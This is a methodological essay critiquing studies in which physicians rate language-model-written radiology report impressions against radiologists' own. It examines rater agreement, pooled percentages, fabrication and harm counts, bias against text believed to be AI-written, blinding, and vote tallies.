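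*Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System* (2024) gives an example of a comparison that a rater might skip. In this system, one language model drafts the impression and another compares it with the findings. One draft included the line "Unchanged mild pulmonary edema not seen on this study, but previously noted." The second model flagged the line as inconsistent with the findings, and the first revised the draft. The line contradicts itself, since edema (fluid in the lungs) that is no longer visible has changed. The findings could not settle whether an earlier scan had shown edema.

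Raters may also have different ideas about what counts as incorrect. Phadke and colleagues, who scored the same three qualities from 1 to 3, gave their raters no training, to avoid steering their judgments. Among the three radiologists who had not written the reports, agreement was 0.67 on conciseness, 0.30 on completeness and 0.03 on correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on correctness may also be low because the scores were so high. All three sources of impressions averaged between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3, and when nearly every score is the highest one, a few stray low scores are enough to bring measured agreement close to chance.

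### The Stanford study

Van Veen and colleagues' study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2024. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, researchers still cite the study as evidence that models can summarize medical text better than physicians.

The researchers tested eight models on four kinds of medical text: radiology findings, patients' questions, progress notes from intensive care, and doctor-patient conversations. They used automatic scores to choose GPT-4 with as many examples in its prompt as would fit. For each new radiology report, a program selected the most similar reports and their impressions from a training set as examples. The prompt described the model as an expert medical professional and asked for an impression "with minimal text". Physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with existing human ones for every kind of text except the conversations,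 which were too long to read in quantity.

Five board-certified radiologists judged the same 100 pairs of impressions, each with one by GPT-4 and one from the original report. The two appeared in random order with no source given. The researchers standardized capitalization, punctuation and line breaks so that formatting would not reveal the source.

The human impressions came from routine care. Van Veen and colleagues used three public collections, two of chest X-ray reports and one of CT and MRI reports from intensive care patients. The human impressions in the comparison averaged 44 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average was 14 and 22 tokens in the two chest X-ray collections and 61 in the CT and MRI collection, so the sample probably leaned towards CT and MRI reports, which are harder to summarize than the many normal X-rays in the 2018 study.

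The raters answered each question on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the answers to scores from -10 (strongest preference for the human impression) to 10 (strongest preference for GPT-4's). A score of 0 meant the two were equal.

| Radiologist | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | -0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | -1.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
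| 5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | -0.6 |
| All five | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Agreement | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

If the five options were evenly spaced, a slight preference counts as 5 points. The average for completeness is then a little over half a slight preference per pair, and the average for correctness is about a third of one. All five radiologists leaned towards GPT-4 on both questions, although on completeness the fourth leaned almost six times as strongly as the third. On conciseness, two leaned towards GPT-4 and three towards the human impressions, and the overall average was 0.0. The conciseness scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.3, so raters must often have seen a difference, but their preferences cancelled out.

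The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, for which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Van Veen and colleagues cite the positive values to support the reliability of the scores, but the values describe the average of all five radiologists' scores, which is more reliable than one radiologist's scores. Under the standard conversion, the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single radiologist's scores is only about 0.14 to 0.22. Using five raters therefore improved on the 2018 study and Liu and colleagues' study, which each used one.

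The similar length of the impressions also supports the completeness result. A longer summary can easily include more, but GPT-4's impressions averaged 47 tokens, hardly more than the radiologists' 44. As in the Beijing study, the examples in the prompt probably helped keep the model's text to the usual length.

Van Veen and colleagues note that they could not check whether GPT-4 was trained on any of the public reports. If it was, it might have memorized some of the impressions. Its text would then resemble the human-written impressions, which would raise its automatic scores but wouldn't obviously lead radiologists to prefer its version.

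The correctness result looked even stronger in *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), the version of the preprint from October 2023. It stated that in 500 comparisons (100 pairs and five radiologists) no radiologist had ever preferred the human impression on correctness. The later version drops this statement, and its figures contradict it. Radiologist 3 had an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2 on correctness. If this rater had never given a score below 0, the standard deviation could have been at most

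$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.6 - 0.6^2} \approx 2.4$$

because a given average allows the widest spread when every score is either 0 or 10. Radiologist 3 must therefore have found the human impression more correct in at least some pairs. The same calculation shows that radiologist 2 did too. GPT-4 still did better on average, but radiologists sometimes caught it making the worse error.

### What the headline percentages combine

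According to the abstract, GPT-4's summaries were better than the expert's in 36% of cases and equivalent in 45%, so the expert's were better in the remaining 19%. These figures pool three tasks, only one of which is radiology. The other two, summaries of patients' questions and of progress notes, were judged by five hospital physicians, not radiologists.

The percentages also pool the three questions, because nobody asked the raters which summary they preferred overall. Each task had 100 pairs, five raters and three questions, which gives 1,500 answers about radiology and 4,500 across all three tasks. A "case" in the abstract is one of these answers. If ties count as wins, as in the 2018 abstract, GPT-4 reaches 81% and the experts 64%.

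One rater's answers show how pooling can affect the total. For summaries of patients' questions, the fourth hospital physician's scores had a mean and standard deviation of 0.0 on both correctness and conciseness, so this physician must have rated all 100 pairs equal on both. Those 200 answers make up about a tenth of all the ties in the study. The physician may have been right to see no difference, since each summary was a single short question, but these ties are not evidence about radiology impressions.

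Pooling doesn't necessarily flatter GPT-4's radiology results. The average scores by task were:

| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Patients' questions | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Progress notes | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

GPT-4's advantage in completeness and correctness was largest in radiology, which was also the only task where it had no advantage in conciseness. The researchers suggest the prompt may be responsible, because "minimal text" is vaguer than the limits in the other two prompts, such as 15 words for a patient's question. The radiology equivalents of the 36% wins, 45% ties and 19% losses can't be calculated from the averages.

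Later publications have repeated the pooled figures without this distinction. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives the 45% and 36% as results for radiology reports and clinical records together. Phadke and colleagues cite the Stanford study as agreeing with their finding that fine-tuning on local reports closes the gap with radiologists, but the GPT-4 that the Stanford raters judged had examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

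Bednarczyk and colleagues dispute the claim that models can outperform medical experts. Much of their argument is about the field as a whole. Half of the 30 studies they reviewed used data from one family of intensive care records, MIMIC, and only two tested a model on data from a source other than the one used to develop it. They also doubt that there is a practical need to automate the impression. These are good reasons not to apply the Stanford result to other hospitals, but they don't explain why five radiologists found GPT-4's impressions more complete on the reports they saw.

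### Fabrications by the model and by experts

Van Veen and colleagues also counted fabricated information, which they divided into three types. The percentages are shares of the samples they examined.

| Type of fabrication | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Change of an existing fact into an incorrect one | 2% | 4% |
| Invention of information that the source text does not imply | 5% | 12% |

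The paper doesn't give these rates by task or enough information to work them out, so they can't be quoted as the frequency of fabrication in GPT-4's or radiologists' impressions. It also doesn't explain who classified the errors or how. Even the overall rate is uncertain, because one summary may contain more than one type of fabrication. Depending on the overlap, 6% to 13% of GPT-4's summaries contained a fabrication, compared with 12% to 25% of the experts'.

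The published examples suggest that the mix of errors varied by task. The example of ambiguity comes from a patient's question, where GPT-4 kept the phrase "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage) and the expert changed it to "diabetic neuropathy", which makes diabetes the cause. The examples of invention come from the progress notes, where GPT-4 listed several conditions that the researchers judged incorrect, including eosinophilia (an excess of one type of white blood cell). The radiology example is an impression in which the human writer confused left and right.

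The researchers use such cases to argue that the usual worry about invented content overlooks what experts invent. One expert's summary of a progress note included a urinary tract infection that the note didn't support. The physician rating it noticed the error and assumed that the model had made it. The researchers suggest that if experts fabricate information more often than the model does, using the model could reduce the amount of fabricated information in medical records. In *AI can outperform humans writing medical summaries*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Van Veen says more broadly that anyone who summarizes medical records may introduce an error.

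Studies that count only the model's errors miss the errors radiologists make. For example, a radiologist might write "right" for "left", which could lead to treatment on the wrong side. A model that copies the findings accurately would avoid this mistake.

The 12% for invention by experts is harder to interpret. The definition measures faithfulness to the source text by counting any information that a reader can't infer from it, and the experts often knew more than the text contained. Physicians caring for the patients wrote the problem lists that served as summaries of the progress notes. The one who listed a urinary tract infection may have made a mistake, or may have seen a test result that was not in the note. Radiologists also had the images. Some of the experts' "inventions" may therefore have been true, and how often they wrote something false about a patient is unknown. GPT-4 had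 no such additional information. Neither did the experts who condensed patients' questions, so separate rates for that task would have made a fairer comparison.

### The harm analysis

Errors also differ in how much harm they could cause. Van Veen and colleagues added an analysis of possible harm to their paper after its October 2023 version. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Van Veen and colleagues assessed risks to patient safety.

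The analysis covered 27 pairs of radiology impressions and 44 pairs of progress-note summaries. The researchers describe these as the pairs in which raters had found a difference in completeness or correctness, meaning that at least one physician strongly preferred one summary or at least two slightly preferred it. Physicians then saw each pair again without its source. The researchers told them that one summary was more complete or correct and asked what might happen if a clinician used the worse one. The physicians rated the extent of possible harm as none, mild or moderate, or severe harm or death, and its likelihood as low, medium or high.

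The researchers report that the likelihood of harm was 14% for the experts' summaries and 12% for GPT-4's, and that the extent of harm was 22% and 16%, respectively. They calculated these figures as shares of all samples, assuming that every pair outside the analysis would cause no harm. They don't explain how they turned three-level ratings into single percentages or give separate results for radiology.

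That assumption is reasonable for comparing two summaries, because raters had found little difference between those in the excluded pairs, but it doesn't work for measuring safety. If both impressions omitted the adrenal nodule in the invented case, raters would find them equally complete and the pair would count as harmless, even though neither would prompt anyone to investigate the nodule. An error in only one impression would also count as harmless if every rater missed it. A fabricated comparison with an earlier scan could easily go uncounted, since raters were told to disregard such comparisons.

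The question to the physicians also assumed that one summary in each pair was worse. Impressions A and B don't fit that assumption, because B is more complete, while A is more correct in leaving out the unsupported "new since the prior CT". If the researchers presented A as the worse one, the physicians would consider the harm of missing the adrenal nodule, but nobody would assess the possible harm if a clinician believed that the lung nodule was new. Telling physicians that a summary is worse may also lead them to expect harm. That probably affected both sources in the same way, so it would raise the percentages more than change the comparison.

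The number of radiology pairs selected is also hard to reconcile with the scores. Radiologist 2's completeness scores averaged 3.6, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If the five answers were worth -10, -5, 0, 5 and 10, those figures require a strong preference in at least 40 of the 100 pairs. One strong preference was supposed to be enough to select a pair, so the rule should have selected at least 40 radiology pairs instead of 27. Either the answers had different values or the researchers used a narrower rule than they describe. If the rule was narrower, the researchers treated some pairs as harmless even though a radiologist had seen a large difference between the impressions.

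The harm percentages raise a similar doubt. The analysis covered 71 of the 200 pairs in the two tasks, or 35.5%. If 22% and 16% are the shares of pairs in which the expert's and GPT-4's summaries, respectively, could cause harm, they add up to 38%, more than the analysis covered. Some pairs may have counted against both sources, or the percentages may mean something else. Without knowing how the researchers calculated them, we can't conclude much from differences as small as 2 points in likelihood and 6 in extent.

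Phadke and colleagues avoided the selection problem by asking raters to score possible harm for every impression, whether or not they had found a difference. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 1 meant little or no harm, the average likelihood of harm ranged from 1.01 to 1.14 across all rater groups and sources. This is somewhat reassuring about the errors that raters noticed, but an invented statement that a rater believed would still have received a 1.

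## Who judges, and how authorship affects the score

A radiologist may give an impression full marks because it reads like their own, while a colleague finds it badly organized and the surgeon who ordered the scan finds it clear. Raters may also give a lower score if they suspect that a model wrote the text. Researchers try to prevent this by not telling raters who wrote each impression, but raters can still guess from its length and style. Blinding also doesn't remove the effects of a rater's habits or profession.

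### Physicians rate their own impressions highest

In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, Tie, Shin and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had physicians judge both their own impressions and their colleagues'. The researchers first fine-tuned twelve models on about 31,000 PET reports. These reports are long, with a median of 346 words in the findings and 86 in the impression. Each report came with a code word for the physician who had read the scan, so the model could learn that physician's habits. The rater study used PEGASUS, a model from 2020. Its scores are now outdated, but the way physicians judged each other's writing is still informative.

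The habits the model learned included medical advice. In one published example, the findings mention a left adrenal nodule. When imitating a physician who writes at length, the model called the nodule indeterminate and recommended a dedicated CT or MRI. When imitating a terser colleague, it wrote that the nodule could be followed on future scans. A rater who prefers one version may therefore be judging how to manage adrenal nodules as well as the writing style.

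Three nuclear medicine physicians each reviewed 24 reports, twelve of their own and twelve by other physicians. For every report, they judged the original impression and one that the model had written in the original physician's style. They scored six qualities from 1 to 3: unnecessary additions, omissions, factual correctness, clarity and organization, interpretation (including the use of jargon), and recommendations. They also gave a utility score from 1 to 5 for how much they would have to change the impression if it were a first draft. A 5 meant no changes, a 4 minor changes and a 3 moderate changes, while anything lower was unacceptable. The average utility scores were:

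| Reports | Physician's impression | Model's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's own | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| Colleagues' | 4.03 | 3.0 to 3.3 |

The range in the last cell follows from other figures in the paper. Of the model's 72 impressions, 20 scored 5, 23 scored 4, 17 scored 3, and the other 12 scored 1 or 2, for a total of 255 to 267 points. The 36 impressions for the raters' own reports received 147 of those points, which leaves 108 to 120 for the 36 on colleagues' reports.

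Tie and colleagues conclude from the averages of 4.08 and 4.03 that the model's impressions were about as useful as those of other physicians, but the two averages come from different reports. When raters judged a physician's impressions and the model's on the same reports, the physician's scored higher, by about 0.7 points on the raters' own reports and by 0.7 to 1.0 on their colleagues' reports. The model's scores matched the physician's only when the model imitated the rater's style and the physician wrote in a different one.

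That comparison might still help a physician decide whether to work with drafts in their own style, by indicating whether these need more editing than a colleague's impressions. But it can't show that the model summarizes findings as well as a physician does. It is also imprecise, because with 36 impressions in each group, the true difference could be about half a point in either direction.

The raters marked down their colleagues' impressions and the model's for different reasons. Compared with the raters' own impressions, their colleagues' scored lower mainly on clarity and organization (2.50 against 2.92) and on unnecessary additions (2.75 against 2.94). The model's scored lower on factual correctness (2.58 against 2.97), recommendations (2.69 against 3.00) and interpretation (2.78 against 2.94). The averages for factual correctness imply that only one of the raters' own 36 impressions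 fell short of full marks, compared with between 8 and 15 of the model's. The utility score does not show this difference because it measures how much editing an impression needs. Reordering a colleague's sentences can take as long as correcting a false statement, but a reader who overlooks the false statement may harm a patient.

The share of "clinically acceptable" drafts is even less informative. Raters found 89% (32 of 36) acceptable for their own reports, the figure in the abstract, and 78% (28 of 36) for their colleagues' reports. Both figures include drafts that needed moderate changes. In one of these, the model attributed a slightly larger nodule in the neck to inflammation after treatment and recommended watching it. The physician had written that it might be a metastasis and recommended a biopsy. The rater objected that the model was too definite but gave the draft a 3, which counted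 as acceptable.

Physicians probably had reasons besides style for scoring their own impressions so high. They presumably still agreed with their own medical judgments, and some may have remembered the case or recognized their phrasing, even though the researchers had hidden who interpreted each scan. A study that uses the original authors as raters is therefore a harder test for the model than one that uses outsiders. In the study by Phadke and colleagues, the original authors preferred their own impressions to the fine-tuned model's by 9 percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance, while independent radiologists had almost no preference.

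### Impressions taken for human and for AI

The Wisconsin raters probably knew which impressions came from the model. Tie and colleagues don't mention hiding this, and the raters refer to the "AI impression" in their published comments. The raters' opinions of AI may therefore account for some of the model's shortfall.

Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4’s Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, hid the source of each impression from the raters. At the Technical University of Munich, a radiologist wrote reports for 25 chest X-rays from a public collection. GPT-4 then wrote three impressions for each case, one from the radiologist's findings, one from the X-ray alone and one from both. Four radiologists scored all the impressions in random order, with the findings and the X-ray in front of them. They rated coherence, factual consistency, comprehensiveness and freedom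 from potential harm from 1 to 5 each, for a total between 4 and 20. They also guessed whether a human or an AI model had written each impression, without knowing how many of each there were.

Impressions that a rater took for human averaged 18.11 points, and those taken for AI averaged 13.41. The researchers interpret the 4.7-point difference as bias against AI, but the raters may instead have noticed that a text was poor and concluded that a model wrote it. The results for each source make it possible to test both explanations. The last column of the table shows the average each source would have had if only the rater's guess about authorship affected the score, with every text taken for human scoring 18.11 and every text taken for AI scoring 13.41.

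| Source of the impression | Taken for AI | Average score | Expected if only the guess mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 13% | 18.47 | 17.50 |
| GPT-4, findings only | 61% | 16.95 | 15.24 |
| GPT-4, findings and X-ray | 63% | 15.54 | 15.15 |
| GPT-4, X-ray only | 87% | 10.97 | 14.02 |

Bias alone does not explain these scores. The impressions that GPT-4 wrote from the X-ray alone scored 3 points lower than the raters' guesses about authorship would predict, so the raters must also have disliked something in the text. Early GPT-4 was poor at reading X-rays, and when raters thought one of these impressions was written by AI, they cited factual errors as the reason 85% of the time.

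Differences between the sources don't explain everything either. If a text's score depended only on its source, texts taken for human would still have come out ahead, because the radiologist wrote about half of them but only about 6% of those taken for AI. The gap would have been 2.6 points, though, and not 4.7. Texts from the same source must therefore also have scored lower when a rater took them for AI. If this difference was equally large for every source, it was about 2.9 points. (That is more than the 2.1 points left over, because the average for each source already includes part of the effect.)

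The 2.9-point difference could come from bias against text that raters believed was AI-written, or from raters taking the weaker texts within each source for AI. This matters for the study's main result because raters judged the impressions GPT-4 wrote from the findings to be AI-written 48 percentage points more often than the radiologist's. If the whole difference were bias, it would have lowered GPT-4's average score by about 1.4 points relative to the radiologist's, nearly all of the radiologist's 1.5-point lead.

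Weaker texts surely account for some of the 2.9 points. In the preprint, *Evaluation of GPT-4 for Chest X-Ray Impression Generation* (2023), raters mistook the radiologist's impression for AI 13 times, and six of those times they gave an error as the reason. They evidently treated errors as a sign of AI, like the physician in the Stanford study who attributed an expert's invented urinary tract infection to the model. The preprint's abstract also describes the bias as an effect of quality on perceived authorship, with raters perceiving highly rated impressions as human. The published article instead stresses that believing an impression was written by AI might lower its rating.

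Raters recognized 61% of the impressions GPT-4 wrote from the findings, and across all four sources they guessed correctly 298 times out of 400, or 74.5%. Since GPT-4 wrote three of every four texts, always answering "AI" would have been right 75% of the time. The raters could still tell the sources apart to some extent, because they called the radiologist's impressions AI much less often than GPT-4's.

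### Changing the label on the same text

Researchers can isolate bias by giving the same text different labels. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say*, using diagnostic advice on eight chest X-rays. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers randomly attributed it either to an experienced radiologist, "Dr. S. Johnson", or to an AI system called CHEST-AI. They described both as performing at expert level. On a seven-point scale, the 138 radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when it was attributed to the human. Among 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the difference was 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

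Half a point on that scale corresponds to about 1.4 points on the Munich scale, roughly half of the 2.9 points in question. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because Gaube and colleagues told their participants the source, whereas the Munich raters were guessing and may have been unsure. Two of the four questions behind the rating also asked how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it again, and a physician could answer those differently without thinking any less of the advice. The label made no clear difference to the physicians' diagnoses.

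Labelling advice as AI-generated doesn't always lower its ratings. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians rated it higher when it had an AI label. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, by contrast, readers found medical advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had written it, though no harder to understand. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI just as low. If clinicians react the same way, they might rate an impression that a radiologist has checked and edited somewhat lower once they learn that a model drafted it.

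Newer models are probably harder to recognize than GPT-4 was in 2023. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could recognize newer models' writing outside radiology, using abstracts of urology papers. Eight urologists read 60 abstracts, 15 by the papers' authors and 45 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They judged Claude's abstracts to be human 60% of the time, almost as often as the human ones. Urologists who felt sure of their guesses were no more accurate, and the urologists agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

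If raters can't tell which impressions a model wrote, a dislike of AI can't selectively lower the model's scores, but it can still affect the scores of individual texts, including those by humans. Hack and colleagues cite an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke* in which reviewers guessed the source correctly half the time, yet were strongly biased against essays they suspected were AI-written. In a comparison of impressions, wrong guesses like these would add noise to the scores and could make a real difference between models and radiologists harder to detect.

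### Radiologists and the physicians who order scans

Raters who don't know who wrote an impression may still judge it differently depending on their jobs. Radiologists know how impressions usually look and which statements the findings can support. Referring physicians, who order the scans, need to decide what to do next.

Sun, Ong and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups in *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports*. One senior radiologist and three residents (physicians in specialist training) at Weill Cornell Medicine dictated 50 chest X-ray reports, and GPT-4 wrote an impression from each report's findings. Three other radiologists and two referring physicians then scored the dictated and GPT-4 impressions from 1 to 5 on the four qualities that the Munich team later adopted.

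The radiologists rated the human impressions better on coherence, comprehensiveness, factual consistency and potential harm. The referring physicians disagreed on two of these, finding GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful. All six differences had P values below 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain these raters' scores on these reports. The P values don't indicate how large the differences were, and two physicians are too few to represent everyone who orders X-rays.

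The main complaints about GPT-4 were unsupported statements, missing information and an "illusion" of certainty. Some of the omissions may be due to the prompt's instruction to write a "short one-line impression", which forces a model to leave something out when the findings describe several problems. Yet Sun and colleagues report that some referring physicians favoured GPT-4 partly because they thought it less likely to miss important information. The two groups may have had different ideas of what was important.

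The raters' beliefs about who wrote each impression may also have affected the scores, since Sun and colleagues don't say whether the raters were blinded. Ziegelmayer and colleagues raise this possibility because they used much the same questions and X-rays from the same collection, and their blinded radiologists did not rate the impressions GPT-4 wrote from the findings significantly lower than the human ones. This is only weak evidence that blinding made the difference. Their Munich study had half as many cases, so it could more easily miss a real gap, and its prompt did not limit GPT-4 to one line. The radiologist's impressions also had a higher average score than GPT-4's in Munich.

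When judging coherence, it makes sense to side with the referring physicians, because impressions are written for them. The case is weaker for potential harm, because a rater has to notice an error before judging it harmful. In the labelling experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice, but physicians in internal and emergency medicine rated it only 0.4 points lower. About 42% of those physicians made the wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, compared with 28% of radiologists. Participants had to interpret an X-ray, which is harder than checking an impression against written findings. Still, a low harm rating from a referring physician may partly mean that the physician trusted the text.

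The two professions don't always disagree. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (2026), Zanardo, Albano and colleagues had five physicians judge whole reports, not just impressions, on MRI scans of the lower spine. Radiologists at a hospital in Milan wrote 104 of the reports, and GPT-4o wrote 21. The raters knew that both kinds were present, but not the proportions or the source of each report. All five found the radiologists' reports easier to understand. The table gives their median scores for ease of understanding, out of 5, followed by their guesses about the source.

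| Rater | GPT-4o's reports | Radiologists' reports | GPT-4o reports recognized (of 21) | Radiologists' reports taken for AI (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 2 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Resident 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Resident 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| General practitioner | 3 | 4 | 17 | 39 |
| Orthopedic surgeon | 3 | 5 | 19 | 25 |

In the study by Zanardo and colleagues, the general practitioner mistook 4 of GPT-4o's 21 reports for human ones and the surgeon mistook 2, while the radiologist mistook 7 and the two residents 18 and 7. These counts contradict the paper's conclusion that non-specialist readers in particular made this mistake. The two non-radiologists caught more of GPT-4o's reports partly because they suspected AI more often, and they also wrongly labeled many of the radiologists' reports as AI-written. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a reader who answered "human"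 every time would have been right about 83.2% of the reports. Only the radiologist (88.0%) and the second resident (94.4%) did better.

The first resident thought humans had written 18 of GPT-4o's 21 reports, and suspected AI more often in the radiologists' reports than in GPT-4o's. Yet this resident gave the impressions in GPT-4o's reports a median score of 2, compared with 5 for those in the radiologists' reports. Prejudice against AI can't explain the low scores, since the resident mostly believed that humans had written GPT-4o's reports. The Munich raters seem to have treated poor quality as a sign of AI, but this resident did not.

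The scores are weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o writes, because its reports and the radiologists' reports described different patients. The researchers made up clinical scenarios for GPT-4o to write reports from, so part of the difference in scores may come from those scenarios. The raters also had no images, and judged a conclusion's accuracy by whether it fitted the rest of the report.

Differences between individual raters can be as large as those between professions. The second resident gave GPT-4o's impressions a median score of 4, while the radiologist and the first resident each gave them a median of 2. Hu and colleagues found a similar spread among the three clinicians who scored impressions in Beijing. A study with only one or two raters from each profession can't separate the effect of a person's job from how strictly that person scores. The disagreement that Sun and colleagues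 found still has some support from a larger group. In the study by Phadke and colleagues, the three oncologists had no clear preference among impressions that the radiologists ranked very differently.

### What blinding can and cannot hide

Blinding prevents a rater from marking a text down simply because it is labeled "AI", or from giving a respected colleague the benefit of the doubt. But the text itself may contain enough clues for the rater to work out the source.

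Length is the most obvious clue to authorship. In the study by Phadke and colleagues, GPT-4.1's impressions were nearly twice as long as the radiologists', and raters saw them side by side. After a few reports, anyone would notice that one of the three texts was usually much longer. Even without guessing that a model wrote it, a rater who disliked the first few long impressions could start marking down the long one out of habit, without reading it as carefully as the others.

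Wording can also reveal the source. For *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions*, researchers in Ottawa gave ChatGPT-4o a fixed vocabulary for expressing certainty and a template for organizing the text, while the trainees used for comparison wrote as they normally would. The raters were blinded, but the researchers concede that stylistic cues might have partly revealed the source. Content can reveal it too. If an impression mentions a change since an earlier scan that the findings don't describe, an experienced rater may suspect that it was written by someone who had seen the images.

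Researchers can remove some of these clues. The Stanford team did this with formatting, and used its prompt to do the same with length. Asking a model for a certain length before it writes is reasonable, because a hospital could do the same. Shortening its text afterwards is more questionable, because raters would then judge text the model didn't write. If radiologists would have to read and trim the long version in practice, its length is a real fault, and raters should see it.

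To find out whether blinding worked, researchers can ask raters to guess the source and calculate Bang's blinding index. For each source, this is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "unsure"}}$$

An index of 0 means that correct and wrong guesses balance out, and 1 means that every guess was correct. Researchers usually regard values between -0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* describes a trial in which senior radiologists received diagnostic material from either an AI system or a junior radiologist. The senior radiologists were unsure of the source in almost half the cases, and the index was 0.007 for the AI system and -0.031 for the junior radiologists. The guesses in the Munich study give an index of 0.22 for the impressions GPT-4 wrote from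 the findings, just outside the usual limit, and 0.74 for the radiologist's impressions, most of which the raters recognized as human.

A high index can reflect recognizable errors rather than style. GPT-4's impressions written from the X-ray alone also have an index of 0.74, and most of those were recognizable by their errors. It is better to ask raters to guess the source after they finish scoring, because asking earlier could prompt them to look for signs of AI while they judge the text.

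Even then, the guesses can't show how much a rater's belief about authorship changed a score, because the quality of the text may have influenced both the guess and the score. A stronger test would be to tell some raters that a radiologist wrote an impression and tell others that a model wrote the same one, as Gaube and colleagues did with diagnostic advice. Neither Ziegelmayer and colleagues nor Zanardo and colleagues varied the label, so their results can't show how many points raters take off an identical impression when they suspect AI wrote it.

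## How individual choices become a verdict

After the raters choose, researchers add up the choices, work out whether a lead could be due to chance, and put the result into words. Each step can change the conclusion. The April 2026 study by Phadke and colleagues compared radiologists' impressions of 200 cancer CT scans with those of Rad AI's fine-tuned model and of GPT-4.1. It is a useful example because the paper contains enough figures to reconstruct most of the tally.

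Rad AI sells the fine-tuned model and paid for the research and its publication. Phadke and colleagues disclose that five of them are current or former employees, who may hold equity in the company, and that two have contracts. They state that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, but all five people who did the statistical analysis give Rad AI as an affiliation, and one of them, Phadke, wrote the first draft. The raters didn't know the source of each text, so the company's interest can't easily have influenced their votes. It could more easily have affected the wording of the conclusions and the design, such as the decision to give GPT-4.1 no example reports.

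### Recovering the votes

The four original authors each judged 50 of their own reports, for a total of 200 choices. The three independent radiologists and the three oncologists judged 80 reports each, so each of those groups made 240 choices and rated 40 of the 200 reports twice.

The paper gives the differences between the vote shares but not the shares themselves. Among the original authors, the radiologist's impression led Rad AI's by 9.0 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 48.5. If every rater named exactly one favourite, the three shares add up to 100%, so the radiologist's share $r$ satisfies

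$$r + (r - 9.0) + (r - 48.5) = 100$$

and must be 52.5%. The same calculation for the other groups gives these votes:

| Raters | Radiologist | Rad AI's model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 105 (52.5%) | 87 (43.5%) | 8 (4.0%) |
| Independent radiologists | 102 (42.5%) | 105 (43.8%) | 33 (13.8%) |
| Oncologists | 73 (30.4%) | 86 (35.8%) | 81 (33.8%) |

These shares also reproduce the effect sizes in the paper, which suggests that there were no ties. If so, a rater who saw no difference between two texts still had to pick one. In the 2018 Stanford study, which allowed ties, the radiologist called 51 of 100 pairs equal. If the raters here saw as little difference between the radiologist's text and Rad AI's, many of their votes were close to random, and we can't tell how many from the counts.

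Adding up all 680 votes gives 280 for the radiologists, 278 for Rad AI's model and 122 for GPT-4.1. These totals depend on how many people of each profession the researchers recruited. GPT-4.1 received a third of the oncologists' votes and almost none of the original authors', so its share of the total would have been larger in a study with more oncologists. Phadke and colleagues sensibly kept the groups' votes separate.

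### How the scores compare with the votes

The raters also scored each impression from 1 to 3 on each question. Higher scores are better, except on the two questions about harm, where lower scores are better.

| Raters | Question | Radiologist | Rad AI's model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | Completeness | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| | Correctness | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| | Conciseness | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
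| | Likelihood of harm | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| | Extent of harm | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Independent radiologists | Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| | Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| | Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| | Likelihood of harm | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| | Extent of harm | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Oncologists | Clarity | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| | Clinical utility | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
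| | Likelihood of harm | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| | Extent of harm | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.05 |

The radiologists who wrote the original impressions chose GPT-4.1's version only 8 times in 200, yet they rated its text the most complete, about as correct as the others and no more harmful. They rated it worse only on conciseness. Its impressions were about twice as long as the others, so length was probably the main reason they voted against it. The oncologists, who did not score conciseness, found GPT-4.1's text the clearest and split their votes almost evenly.

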